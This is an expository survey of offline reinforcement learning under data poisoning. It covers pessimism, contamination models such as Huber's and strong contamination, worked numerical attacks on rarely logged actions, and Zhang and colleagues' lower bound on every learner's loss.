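# Corruption-robust offline reinforcement learning with poisoned datasets

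## Offline reinforcement learning, pessimism and corrupted data

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed log of past decisions, without trying anything out. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, usually in a simulator where mistakes do no harm. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education rarely have a good simulator, because patients, users and students are themselves part of the environment, and careless experiments on them can do harm. Hospitals and companies do keep records of what they did and what followed, and offline learning uses those records instead.

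Offline reinforcement learning depends on an accurate log. An online learner can check a wrong estimate of an action by taking the action again, but an offline learner has only the log, so anyone who can alter part of it can change what the learner believes about its environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of fake reviews that lead recommendation systems to wrong rankings. Researchers call this corruption or poisoning and usually measure it by the corruption fraction ε, the largest share of the records that an adversary may replace.

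Most offline algorithms with guarantees use a safeguard called pessimism, which steers the learner away from actions that rarely appear in the data. Pessimism deals well with scarce data, but altered data are a different problem.

### Decisions, values and the Bellman equation

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in one episode. At step h, taking action a in state s yields a reward with mean $r_h(s,a)$, here between 0 and 1, and leads to a next state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend on the past only through the current state and action.

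A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given the state and the step. Its value is the total reward that it can expect from some point onward:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=h}^{H} r_i(s_i,a_i) \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big].$$

The action value $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed at a. The Bellman equation ties each step to the next:

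$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s')\big], \qquad V_{H+1}^{\pi} = 0.$$

The Bellman operator $\mathbb{B}_h$ maps any function $f$ to the right-hand side with $f$ in place of $V_{h+1}^{\pi}$. If $P$ and $r$ are known, value iteration finds the best policy by starting at the last step, taking the best action in every state, and working backwards with $V_h(s) = \max_a (\mathbb{B}_h V_{h+1})(s,a)$.

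The measure of success throughout is the suboptimality gap, $V_1^{\tilde\pi}(s_1) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)$, which is the expected return of a comparison policy $\tilde\pi$ minus that of the learned policy $\hat\pi$. Both returns are for the real, uncorrupted environment, so looking good on corrupted data does not by itself reduce the gap.

### Learning from a log

An offline learner receives a log of transitions, but not P or r. Each transition (s, a, r, s′) records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The H transitions of one episode form a trajectory.

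A learner can estimate a policy's value by weighting each trajectory by the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the logging policy. Each weight is a product of per-step ratios, so the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon H, which Jiang and Xie call the curse of horizon. Learners usually avoid this by estimating values with regression. The Bellman operator is a conditional expectation, so the learner can approximate it by fitting $r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')$ as a function of (s, a), starting at the last step and working backward. Each fit supplies the targets for the step before it, so an error at a late step, whether from chance or tampering, propagates to the estimates for every earlier decision that leads to it.

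Regression of this kind can go wrong even on clean data. Jiang and Xie recall a result from 1996 in which the repeated fitting diverges despite infinite data and a one-dimensional class of functions that contains the true value function. The trouble is that the intermediate targets can fall outside the class. Much of the theory therefore assumes a linear MDP, in which this cannot happen. A linear MDP has a known feature map φ that turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers, and satisfies

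$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(s')\rangle, \qquad r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h\rangle$$

for some unknown $\mu_h$ and $\theta_h$. Whatever f is, $\mathbb{B}_h f$ is then linear in φ, so a linear fit is always of the right form. A finite table of states and actions is the special case in which φ has a single 1 in the position of the pair (s, a), and d is the number of pairs. With K trajectories, indexed by τ, and a small constant λ, ridge regression gives the weights

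$$\hat w_h = \Lambda_h^{-1} \sum_{\tau=1}^{K} \phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\big(r_h^\tau + \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^\tau)\big), \qquad \Lambda_h = \sum_{\tau=1}^{K} \phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top + \lambda I.$$

How much a learner can get from a log depends on what the log covers. Let ν be the distribution of state-action pairs in the clean data, and $\Sigma_\nu = \mathbb{E}_\nu[\phi\phi^\top]$ its feature covariance matrix. Uniform coverage means that the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_\nu$ is at least some ξ > 0, so that the data inform every feature direction. In a table, ξ is the frequency of the rarest pair and cannot exceed 1/d. Few real logs come near that, since doctors do not prescribe at random. Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover what one comparison policy does. Zhang and colleagues express it by the relative condition number

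$$\kappa = \sup_{w} \frac{w^\top \Sigma_{\tilde\pi}\, w}{w^\top \Sigma_\nu\, w},$$

where $\Sigma_{\tilde\pi}$ is the covariance matrix of the pairs that $\tilde\pi$ visits. In a table, κ is the largest ratio between how often $\tilde\pi$ visits a pair and how often the pair appears in the log. A small κ means good coverage.

### Pessimism and the condition it rests on

Plain value iteration is a poor choice when the logged data covers one good policy well and much else badly. The simplest MDP, with one state and one step, shows why. The learner averages the rewards of each action and picks the action with the highest average. An action tried once or twice can have a high average by luck, and among many rarely tried actions, one probably will. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this effect spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. The choice of action and the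 error in its estimate come from the same data, so the learner tends to pick an action whose value it has overestimated.

The remedy is to rank actions by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. Pessimistic value iteration makes one change to the backward regression. At each step the learner subtracts a pessimism bonus $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from the fitted value,

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = (\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - \Gamma_h(s,a),$$

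clips the result to the possible range, takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ in each state, and passes the maximum back as $\hat V_h$. Here $\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h$ stands for the regression estimate of the Bellman operator. ("Bonus" is a leftover from online learning, where algorithms add the same quantity to encourage exploration.)

The bonus is valid if it is at least as large as the true estimation error:

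$$\big|(\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - (\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big| \le \Gamma_h(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a, h.$$

When this holds, Jin and colleagues proved, the gap to the optimal policy is at most twice the bonuses summed along that policy's path. Zhang and colleagues state the result for any comparison policy:

$$V_1^{\tilde\pi}(s_1) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

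A valid bonus keeps $\hat Q_h$ between $\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1} - 2\Gamma_h$ and $\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1}$. The upper limit ensures that the learner never overestimates its own policy: working back from the last step, $\hat V_1$ is at most the true value of $\hat\pi$. The lower limit ensures that the learner underestimates each step of the comparison policy $\tilde\pi$ by at most $2\Gamma_h$. Since the learner maximises, $\hat V_1$ is at least the value of $\tilde\pi$ minus the sum of these shortfalls. The true value of $\hat\pi$ therefore falls below that of $\tilde\pi$ by at most this sum.

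The size of the bonus matters only at the state-action pairs that $\tilde\pi$ visits, which is why single-policy coverage suffices. Its validity, however, matters at every pair that the learned policy might visit, including those that $\tilde\pi$ never does.

For a linear MDP, Jin and colleagues use the bonus $\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$, with β of order dH up to a logarithmic factor, and prove that it is valid with high probability. If the log covers the optimal policy well, the gap falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. In the tabular case, this bonus is roughly $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ for a state-action pair with n records. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) contrasts a Hoeffding-based bonus of order $H/\sqrt{n}$, which ignores how much outcomes vary, with a tighter one that uses their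 estimated variance.

Bonuses can also be too large to be useful. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025) study problems with more features than records, where only a few features matter and the learner does not know which. A bonus at every state-action pair then becomes so large that the guarantee is vacuous, even on clean data. They instead use an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating and improving a policy and needs no pointwise bonus.

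### How an altered log defeats the bonus

The proof that the bonus is valid assumes that, given the state and action in a record, the reward and next state come from the real environment. Jin and colleagues call this compliance. The guarantee holds however the logger chooses actions, even adversarially, as long as the outcomes are reported honestly. It no longer holds if someone edits the outcomes afterwards, and the strong contamination model goes further by letting an adversary read the clean log before deciding which records to replace.

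A two-action example is enough to see the damage. Take 10,000 one-step records, each with reward 1 for success or 0 for failure. A common action appears 9,800 times with mean reward 0.6, which is also its true mean. A rare action appears 200 times, with 80 successes and a true mean of 0.4. For an average of n rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of radius

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

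that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence the radius is about 0.014 for the common action and 0.096 for the rare one. The lower bounds are 0.586 and 0.304, and the pessimistic learner rightly takes the common action.

Now an adversary turns 100 of the rare action's failures into successes, changing 1% of the log. The rare action has 180 successes in 200 records, an observed mean of 0.9 and a lower bound of about 0.80. The learner switches to the rare action and loses 0.2 in expected reward per decision. With the common action as the comparison policy, the theorem would have bounded this loss by 2 × 0.014, or about 0.027. The rare action's true mean, 0.4, is more than five radii from the centre of the interval that is supposed to contain it.

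The common action is the good one and makes up 98% of the log, so κ is about 1.02, close to the best possible value of 1, and poor coverage does not explain the failure. The adversary left those records alone and edited 100 records of the rare action, which the comparison policy does not take. The theorem needs the bonus to be valid for that action but sets no minimum number of records for it. The 100 edits are 1% of the log but half of the rare action's records, so the effective contamination there is 50%. If the adversary had edited 100 records at random, about two would have been records of the rare action, and its mean would have moved by at most 0.01.

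Jin and colleagues split the suboptimality gap into three parts, and the first is the one that fails in this example. The learner overrates the action it chose by 0.804 − 0.4 = 0.404. It underrates the common action by 0.014. Choosing the action with the higher lower bound contributes 0.586 − 0.804 = −0.218. These add up to the loss of 0.2. A valid bonus guarantees that the first part is never positive, which is how pessimism removes spurious correlation. The attacker deliberately reintroduces this correlation by editing the data so that the first part is positive.

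Changing only the rewards does not affect the Hoeffding bonus, which depends only on n, or the linear bonus, which depends only on $\Lambda_h$ and so only on states and actions. A variance-based bonus does change, but in the wrong direction. If the edits raise an observed success rate from about 0.4 to about 0.9, the observed variance drops from 0.24 to 0.09 and the leading term of the bonus shrinks by about two fifths.

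Some algorithms use an explicit confidence set of value functions instead of a bonus. In Jiang and Xie's version, the learner keeps every candidate whose Bellman error on the data is below a threshold, scores each policy by its worst remaining candidate, and picks the policy with the best score. The threshold is set so that clean data will not exclude the true value function. On the altered log, the true values (0.6 and 0.4) have an apparent squared error of 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.005, because the rare action makes up 2% of the records and its observed mean is off by 0.5. The threshold falls as 1/n, where n is now the total number of records. Once it drops below 0.005, the set excludes the true value function, and the worst-case scores no longer account for it.

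More data at the same ε therefore do not help. If an action makes up a share p of the log, an adversary who spends the whole budget on it controls a share ε/p of its records, and this ratio does not depend on the length of the log. Here it is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The interval meanwhile narrows around the wrong centre:

| Records in the log | Records altered (1%) | Lower bound, rare action | Lower bound, common action | Action chosen |
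|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.54 | common (right) |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.56 | rare (wrong) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.59 | rare (wrong) |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.60 | rare (wrong) |

With 500 records, the interval is so wide that pessimism happens to protect the learner. This protection ends somewhat above 750 records, after which more data only narrows the interval around a mistaken estimate.

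The same holds for general models. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives a lower bound on the gap that is proportional to the total amount of corruption divided by the number of trajectories times a coverage coefficient. The effect of a fixed amount of corruption vanishes as the dataset grows, but the effect of a fixed ε does not, because the total corruption then grows in proportion to the dataset.

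A wider interval would have prevented the learner's mistake in the example. Adding 0.5 to the rare action's radius, to allow for the worst-case effect of 100 edits, brings its lower bound back to 0.304. Computing that allowance requires knowing ε or a good upper limit on it. Zhang and colleagues construct a similar bonus.

Robust MDPs optimise the worst case over a set of environments, but they are designed for an environment that changes after deployment, not for corrupted training data. Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, define the set as a ball around transition probabilities estimated from the log, so a corrupted log moves the ball's centre. The lower bound on performance holds only if the true environment lies inside the set, as Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) note in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally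 Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat contamination of the data before the decision and distribution shift after it as separate problems, and use robust statistics for the first.

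## Contamination models: what the adversary may change

In the two-action example, the adversary read the log and chose which 100 failures to turn into successes. An adversary who couldn't choose its targets this way would have done less damage with the same 1%, and one who could invent whole records would have had more ways to do damage. Saying that an algorithm tolerates a corruption fraction ε therefore means little unless we also specify what the adversary may change, when, and what counts as one change.

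### Models from robust statistics

Peter Huber proposed the oldest of these models in 1964. Each record comes independently from the mixture

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,X + \varepsilon\, Q,$$

where X is the true distribution and Q is any distribution the adversary likes. As Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain, this adversary is oblivious, meaning that it does not see the genuine data, and it can add bad points but cannot remove good ones. The number of bad points is random. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that only its expected value is fixed, at εN for N records. With 10,000 records and ε = 1%, that means 100 bad records, give or take about 10.

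A stronger oblivious adversary may replace X with any distribution within total variation distance ε of it. The adversary can therefore move up to ε of the probability from some records to others, removing good points as well as adding bad ones.

Under strong contamination, the adversary is also no longer oblivious. It inspects N points drawn from X and replaces up to εN of its choice with arbitrary points. The learner receives the resulting dataset without knowing which points the adversary inserted. Diakonikolas and Kane require ε < 1/2.

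In the two-action log, an adversary that can also remove records does more damage than one that can only add them. The rare action, which is the worse one, has only 200 of the 10,000 records. A Huber adversary with ε = 1% can at most add about 100 invented successes for it. The rare action then has about 298 records, an observed mean of 0.60 and a lower bound of 0.52. This is still below the common action's lower bound of 0.59, so the learner chooses correctly. A total-variation adversary can instead fix a rule in advance, such as turning five out of six of the rare action's failures into successes. The rare action's failures are 1.2% of all records, so this rule moves 1% of the probability. It raises the observed mean to about 0.9, and the learner switches to the wrong action. This adversary does as much damage as the one who read the log, but needs to know only how often each kind of record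 occurs.

Even under Huber's model, some error remains no matter how much data is available. Diakonikolas and Kane show that every estimator of the mean of a Gaussian with known variance can be off by an amount of order ε. If two Gaussians have means that differ by this much, the adversary can choose a Q for each so that both produce the same mixture P, and no estimator can distinguish them from samples of P. In one dimension, the median achieves an error of this order.

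### Replacing whole transitions

Zhang and colleagues apply the strong contamination model to offline reinforcement learning. The clean dataset has N transitions, with state-action pairs drawn independently from ν and rewards and next states generated by the real environment. The adversary sees the dataset and may replace any εN transitions with invented ones, choosing the state, action, reward and next state freely. The false reward can be of any size, and the false next state need not be reachable from the recorded state. The conference version of their paper calls this Huber's contamination model, which is misleading because, unlike Huber's, this adversary sees the data and can remove genuine records.

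Editing rewards alone leaves the Hoeffding and linear bonuses unchanged. An adversary who can replace whole transitions also controls states and actions, which is important because they can then corrupt the record counts and the matrix $\Lambda_h$ used to compute those bonuses.

Suppose the two-action problem has a third action that the logger never took. An adversary limited to editing outcomes cannot exploit this action, because it has no records to edit. An adversary who can replace whole transitions can turn 100 records of the common action into 100 successes of the third. The third action then has an observed mean of 1, a Hoeffding radius of 0.136 and a lower bound of 0.86, so the learner prefers it to both others. The effective contamination for the third action is 100%. Even Huber's adversary could do this, since it only requires adding records.

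Removing records can also mislead the learner, even without false outcomes. If the adversary deletes 100 of the rare action's 120 failures and replaces them with ordinary-looking records of the common action, the rare action has 80 successes in 100 records. Its lower bound is 0.66, and the learner again chooses it over the common action. Every remaining record of the rare action is genuine, so checking them individually would not reveal the attack.

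### Corruption during collection

Zhang and colleagues' adversary edits a finished dataset, so changing one transition leaves the others as they were. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) consider an adversary who acts during data collection. At each step, the logger observes the state and chooses an action. The adversary then alters the reward and the next state before the logger sees them, and the logger continues from the altered state.

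Counting altered records works badly in this setting. If a hacked navigation instruction diverts a vehicle at step 3 of a 100-step trip, 98 of the trip's transitions differ from what the log would otherwise have contained. Yet from step 4 onward the records are accurate: the vehicle really was on the other road, and the environment responded as it always does there. Ye and colleagues therefore measure corruption by the change in the Bellman operator. Let $\mathbb{B}_h$ be the operator of the real environment and $\mathbb{B}_h^\tau$ the operator that describes the corrupted rewards and transitions in trajectory τ. The log has cumulative corruption ζ if

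$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{K} \Big|\big(\mathbb{B}_h g_{h+1} - \mathbb{B}_h^{\tau} g_{h+1}\big)(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\Big| \le \zeta,$$

where $g_{h+1}$ is a next-step value function between 0 and 1, and rewards are scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1. Each term is the amount by which tampering changed the expected reward plus next-step value at a pair that the logger really visited. It is at most the change in the reward plus the total variation distance between the true and corrupted next-state distributions. The diverted trip thus contributes to ζ only at step 3, and by at most 1 if the reward there is accurate.

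In this model, the adversary cannot fabricate state-action pairs or delete records, so it could not have inserted the third action or removed the rare action's failures. It can still steer the logger into states that the logger would seldom have reached, which changes what the log covers.

To compare their results with those of Zhang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues set ε = ζ/(nH), where n is the number of trajectories (K above). They reason that if the adversary alters a share ε of the nH transitions and each alteration contributes about 1 to ζ, then ζ is about εnH. But ζ/(nH) is the average change per transition, which equals the altered share only when each altered transition contributes exactly 1.

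Ye and colleagues' own experiments show how far apart the two can be. In the HalfCheetah task, which involves a simulated running robot, they corrupt the rewards of 20% of about a million transitions in two different ways. With a corruption scale of 30 they report ζ = 5.99 million, and with a scale of 3 they report 599,000. Dividing by the number of transitions gives about 6 and 0.6. Neither is 0.2, and the first cannot be a share of anything. (They calculate ζ here as the number of altered transitions times the scale, and acknowledge that this may not hold for their reward corruption.)

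Corruption can also be small as measured by ζ/(nH) but large as measured by ε. If the adversary changes every reward by 0.001 in a dataset of 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps, then ζ = 100 and ζ/(nH) = 0.001. But every record is altered, so ε = 1 and no guarantee for strong contamination applies. The harm is still limited, because no policy's apparent return changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

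The fraction ε does not measure the size of the changes. ζ includes their size but not how concentrated they are, since altering 100 rewards by 1 each also gives ζ = 100. If all 100 rewards belong to one rare action, the changes can determine the learner's estimate of that action. Neither ε nor ζ measures where in the log the adversary acted, and in the two-action example, corrupting 1% of the data was harmless or damaging depending on the location.

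Ye and colleagues say that their setting differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, which is more accurate than their other description of their model as including the fixed fraction as a special case. The fixed fraction can reasonably be converted to their model when the adversary makes edits of bounded size to outcomes, but not when it invents or deletes records.

### Counting transitions, trajectories and changes

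The corruption percentage also depends on whether it counts transitions or trajectories. In a dataset of 1,000 trajectories with H = 100, altering one transition in every trajectory corrupts 1% of the transitions and 100% of the trajectories. Altering all of the transitions in ten trajectories corrupts 1% of both. In general, an adversary who can alter a fraction ε of the transitions can corrupt up to a fraction min(1, Hε) of the trajectories.

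A guarantee that tolerates corruption of 1% of transitions is therefore stronger than one that tolerates corruption of 1% of trajectories. In this log, the transition guarantee covers an adversary who rewrites ten whole trajectories, and also one who alters a single transition in each of eleven, which the trajectory guarantee does not cover. The difference grows with episode length. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses a log of the Atari game Freeway with 2 million transitions in only 976 trajectories. Altering one transition per trajectory would change 0.05% of that log's transitions but corrupt every trajectory.

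Liu and colleagues measure corruption differently depending on when the attack happens. In trajectory-level poisoning, the adversary interferes during data collection and may alter any number of steps in an episode. Liu and colleagues count the affected trajectories in this case, because one alteration can change the rest of the episode. In transition-level poisoning, the adversary edits the log after collection, so they count the edited transitions. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier work on online learning also counted whole episodes, measuring corruption as the share affected.

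Certificates, which guarantee that a trained policy's action or return changes by no more than a stated amount, usually give the budget as a number of changes instead of a fraction. Here the conventions differ by a factor of two. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, use the symmetric difference between the clean log D and the poisoned log $\tilde D$,

$$D \ominus \tilde D = (D \setminus \tilde D) \cup (\tilde D \setminus D),$$

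which contains every trajectory that appears in only one of the two. Adding or removing a trajectory counts as one change. Replacing one counts as two, because the old trajectory appears only in D and the new one only in $\tilde D$. Liu and colleagues count the smallest number of additions, deletions or alterations that turns one log into the other, so a replacement counts as one. A certificate for ten changes thus covers five replaced trajectories under the first convention and ten under the second.

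### The adversary's goal and knowledge

From the corrupted logs its budget allows, the adversary chooses the one that best serves its goal. In most theory, that goal is to lower the return, so it chooses the log that maximizes the suboptimality gap. Wu and colleagues describe bottleneck states, such as the moment in Pong when the ball is about to reach the paddle. One wrong move there can lose the point, so an attacker may only need to change the policy's action in a few such states.

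An attacker may instead want the learner to adopt a particular policy, or to take a particular action in certain states, whether or not the return suffers. For example, a seller may want a recommendation system to favour its products. A backdoor attacker wants the policy to behave normally until a trigger appears in the observation, and then to do something the attacker chose.

The upper bounds from Zhang et al. and Ye et al. hold for every corrupted log within their respective budgets, whatever the attacker's goal. However, they limit only the suboptimality gap. A policy that steers buyers to one seller while barely reducing expected return can satisfy such a bound. So can a policy with a backdoor, if the trigger never occurs in the uncorrupted environment where the gap is measured.

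How much an adversary knows is also separate from how freely it can edit the data. Even an oblivious adversary may know the learning algorithm and the data distribution, but it does not see the actual sample. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also defines adversaries that see the whole sample but can only add points, or only delete them.

Seeing the sample sometimes helps the adversary. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies how to decide whether Gaussian data in d dimensions have mean zero or a mean at least α away from it. When d is very large, the best test needs about $d\varepsilon^3/\alpha^4$ samples against an oblivious adversary and $d\varepsilon^2/\alpha^4$ against one who sees the data, which is a factor of 1/ε more, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's evidence suggests that this gap disappears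 for tests that run in a reasonable time. For estimating the mean, the two adversaries are equally strong.

Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove a general limit on this advantage in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. Any algorithm that withstands an oblivious adversary also withstands the corresponding data-dependent one if it first collects a polynomially larger sample and then runs on a random part of it. The larger sample can be considerably bigger, since their bound on its size grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. The theorem requires independent samples, a condition met by Zhang and colleagues' transitions but not by the successive steps of one trajectory.

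Zhang and colleagues point out that their lower bound on the gap holds even for an oblivious adversary who changes only rewards, so keeping a log secret is a weak defence.

| Model | When the adversary acts | What it may change | Budget | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | Before the draw | Adds points from a distribution of its choice | Share ε on average | Not the sample |
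| Total variation | Before the draw | Shifts the distribution, adding and removing points | ε of the probability | Not the sample |
| Strong contamination | After the draw | Replaces points with anything | εN points | The whole sample |
| Zhang and colleagues | After collection | Whole transitions, including states and actions | εN transitions | The whole log |
| Ye and colleagues | During collection | Rewards and next states | Cumulative corruption ζ | At least the current state and action |
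| Liu and colleagues, transition level | After collection | Adds, deletes or alters transitions | Number of transitions | Any log within the budget allowed |
| Liu and colleagues, trajectory level | During collection | Adds, deletes or alters trajectories | Number of trajectories; a replacement counts as 1 | The environment and all past transitions |
| Wu and colleagues | Before training | Adds, removes or replaces trajectories | Symmetric difference; a replacement counts as 2 | Any log within the budget allowed |

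## The lower bound: an attack on the least-sampled action

In the two-action log, the adversary succeeded because the logger had taken one action only 200 times in 10,000. A more even log would have weakened the attack. With 5,000 records of each action, 100 edits can move an observed mean by at most 0.02. But an even log helps less as the number of actions grows, because each action's share of the log shrinks even if the logger takes them all equally often. Zhang and colleagues used this fact to prove a limit on every algorithm.

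Their theorem covers linear MDPs of dimension d and horizon H under strong contamination:

$$\min_{L,\,\nu}\;\max_{\mathcal{M},\,f}\;\big(V_1^{*}-V_1^{\hat\pi}\big)=\Omega(dH\varepsilon).$$

Here L is the learning algorithm, ν the distribution of logged state-action pairs, $\mathcal{M}$ the environment, f the adversary's strategy and $V_1^{*}$ the value of the optimal policy. The symbol Ω means "at least a constant times". The minimum comes first, so the bound holds even for a learner that designs the log without knowing the environment. The bound does not depend on the number of records, so more data do not help. It holds even if the adversary is oblivious and changes only rewards.

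The limit in the abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper varies between versions. It is dε in the preprint and in the version published at the AISTATS conference in 2022, but Hdε, where H is the horizon, in a copy on a University of Wisconsin page. The theorem in the preprint does include the H, because a learner with one wrong estimate can repeat the same mistake at every step.

### Two environments, one log

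The proof uses a finite table of S states and A actions, so d = SA. The simplest version has one state and d actions that all lead back to it.

The shares of the d pairs in the log add up to 1, so at least one pair, which we call the rare pair, has a share of 1/d or less. About N/d of the N records concern it. The adversary may alter εN records, and if all of them concern the rare pair, it controls a fraction dε of the learner's data on that pair.

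Consider two environments. In the plain environment, one other pair, the rival, gives reward 1 with probability dε/2, and every other pair gives 0. The rich environment is the same except that the rare pair gives reward 1 with probability dε, twice as often as the rival. The adversary leaves the plain environment's log unchanged. In the rich environment, it changes every reward of 1 from the rare pair to 0. There are about N/d × dε = εN such rewards, which matches its corruption budget. The learner then sees the same kind of log in both environments, in which the rival sometimes gives a reward and the rare pair never does.

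Since the logs are alike, the learner behaves the same way in both environments. Suppose it spends a fraction q of its steps on the rival and the rest on the rare pair. Per step, it loses (1 − q)dε/2 in the plain environment and q·dε/2 in the rich one. These losses add up to dε/2, so in at least one environment it loses at least dε/4 per step, or dHε/4 over H steps.

For tables with many states, Zhang and colleagues arrange the states in a tree. At each branching state, half of the actions lead down the tree and the other half lead back to the same state. The tree is shallow enough for the learner to reach any state in about half of the episode. This leaves the other half for collecting rewards and weakens the bound by only a constant factor. The written proof has a small gap. If the rarest pair is an action that leads down the tree, the learner can use it only once per episode, and the bound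 loses its factor of H. Choosing the rarest pair among the actions that loop back fixes this. At least half of all pairs loop back, so the rarest of them has a share of at most 2/d.

The attack can fail by chance if the rare pair turns up more often than expected or succeeds more often than the budget covers. Zhang and colleagues allow a probability of one half for each, so the logs are indistinguishable with probability at least 1/4. Their theorem makes a stronger claim, that the learner succeeds with probability at most 1/4. Two environments cannot establish this, because a learner who tosses a coin between the rival and the rare pair is right half the time in each. The order of the loss does not depend on the stronger claim.

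### Fifty equally logged actions

The attack can also make a bad action look good. With one state, one step and 50 actions, each logged 200 times, the dataset has 10,000 records. At ε = 1%, the adversary may alter 100 of them. If all 100 belong to one action, half of that action's records are corrupted, so the effective contamination is dε = 50%.

Suppose the log shows 150 successes in 200 for one action, a mean of 0.75. Its best rival has a mean of 0.5, which is also the rival's true mean. Two histories fit this log:

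- Nobody touched the log, and the action's true mean is 0.75.
- The true mean is 0.25. The logger recorded 50 successes and 150 failures, and the adversary turned 100 of the failures into successes.

A learner loses 0.25 by taking the action if the log is corrupt, or by taking the rival if the log is clean. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average loss of 0.125 in either case. Knowing that ε is 1% does not help, because both histories are within that limit. Every reward in the log is 0 or 1, so the learner cannot identify a corrupted reward by its value.

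Pessimism does not break the tie either. In the two-action log, subtracting the worst effect of 100 edits from each action's mean would have protected the learner, because the common action had 9,800 records and needed an allowance of only about 0.01. Here all 50 actions need the same allowance of 0.5, so subtracting it leaves the ranking unchanged and the learner still takes the suspicious action.

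As in the two-action log, an adversary who has not seen the sample can follow a fixed rule, here turning two in three of the action's failures into successes. In some samples, this requires slightly more than the budget of 100 edits. The adversary can avoid most such overruns by shifting the action's success rate a little less. With true means of 0.28 and 0.72 instead of 0.25 and 0.75, the budget suffices about 96% of the time, and the learner's loss falls only to 0.22.

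The same calculation for other numbers of actions, still with 10,000 records and ε = 1%, gives:

| Actions, equally logged | Records of each | Effective contamination | Loss in one of the two histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 200 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 0.50 |

With 100 actions, d equals 1/ε and the adversary can rewrite all the data on one action. The loss can then be even larger than in the table. Suppose that one action always pays 1 and the other 99 pay nothing. The adversary turns the good action's 100 successes into failures, which leaves a log of 10,000 failures. The learner can only guess, and if the good action is equally likely to be any of the 100, its expected loss is 0.99. Any guarantee that covers this case must allow for nearly the maximum loss of 1, so it is almost useless. Zhang and colleagues conclude that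 robustness is impossible in general once d reaches 1/ε.

The critical ε is small even in ordinary problems. A tabular problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has d = 10,000, so the critical ε is 0.01%. In a log of a million transitions spread evenly over the state-action pairs, that is 100 altered records.

### Why robust mean estimation does not have this problem

Robust statistics has methods for estimating a high-dimensional mean whose error does not grow with the number of dimensions. These methods are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result because the records carry different information in the two settings, although Zhang and colleagues present their result as a sharp contrast.

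In mean estimation, every record gives information about every coordinate. Suppose that each of the 10,000 records listed the reward that each of the 50 actions would have produced on that occasion. If the adversary falsified all 50 entries in 100 records, 1% of the 10,000 numbers behind each action's mean would be false, and each mean could move by at most 0.01. A real log contains only the chosen action's reward. The learner therefore has to estimate 50 separate means, each from its own 200 records, and the adversary can direct all 100 of its false records at any one of them. Zhang and colleagues call this a multi-task learning effect.

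Better estimators for each action do not solve the problem, because they need contamination below one half, and with 50 actions the effective contamination reaches that limit.

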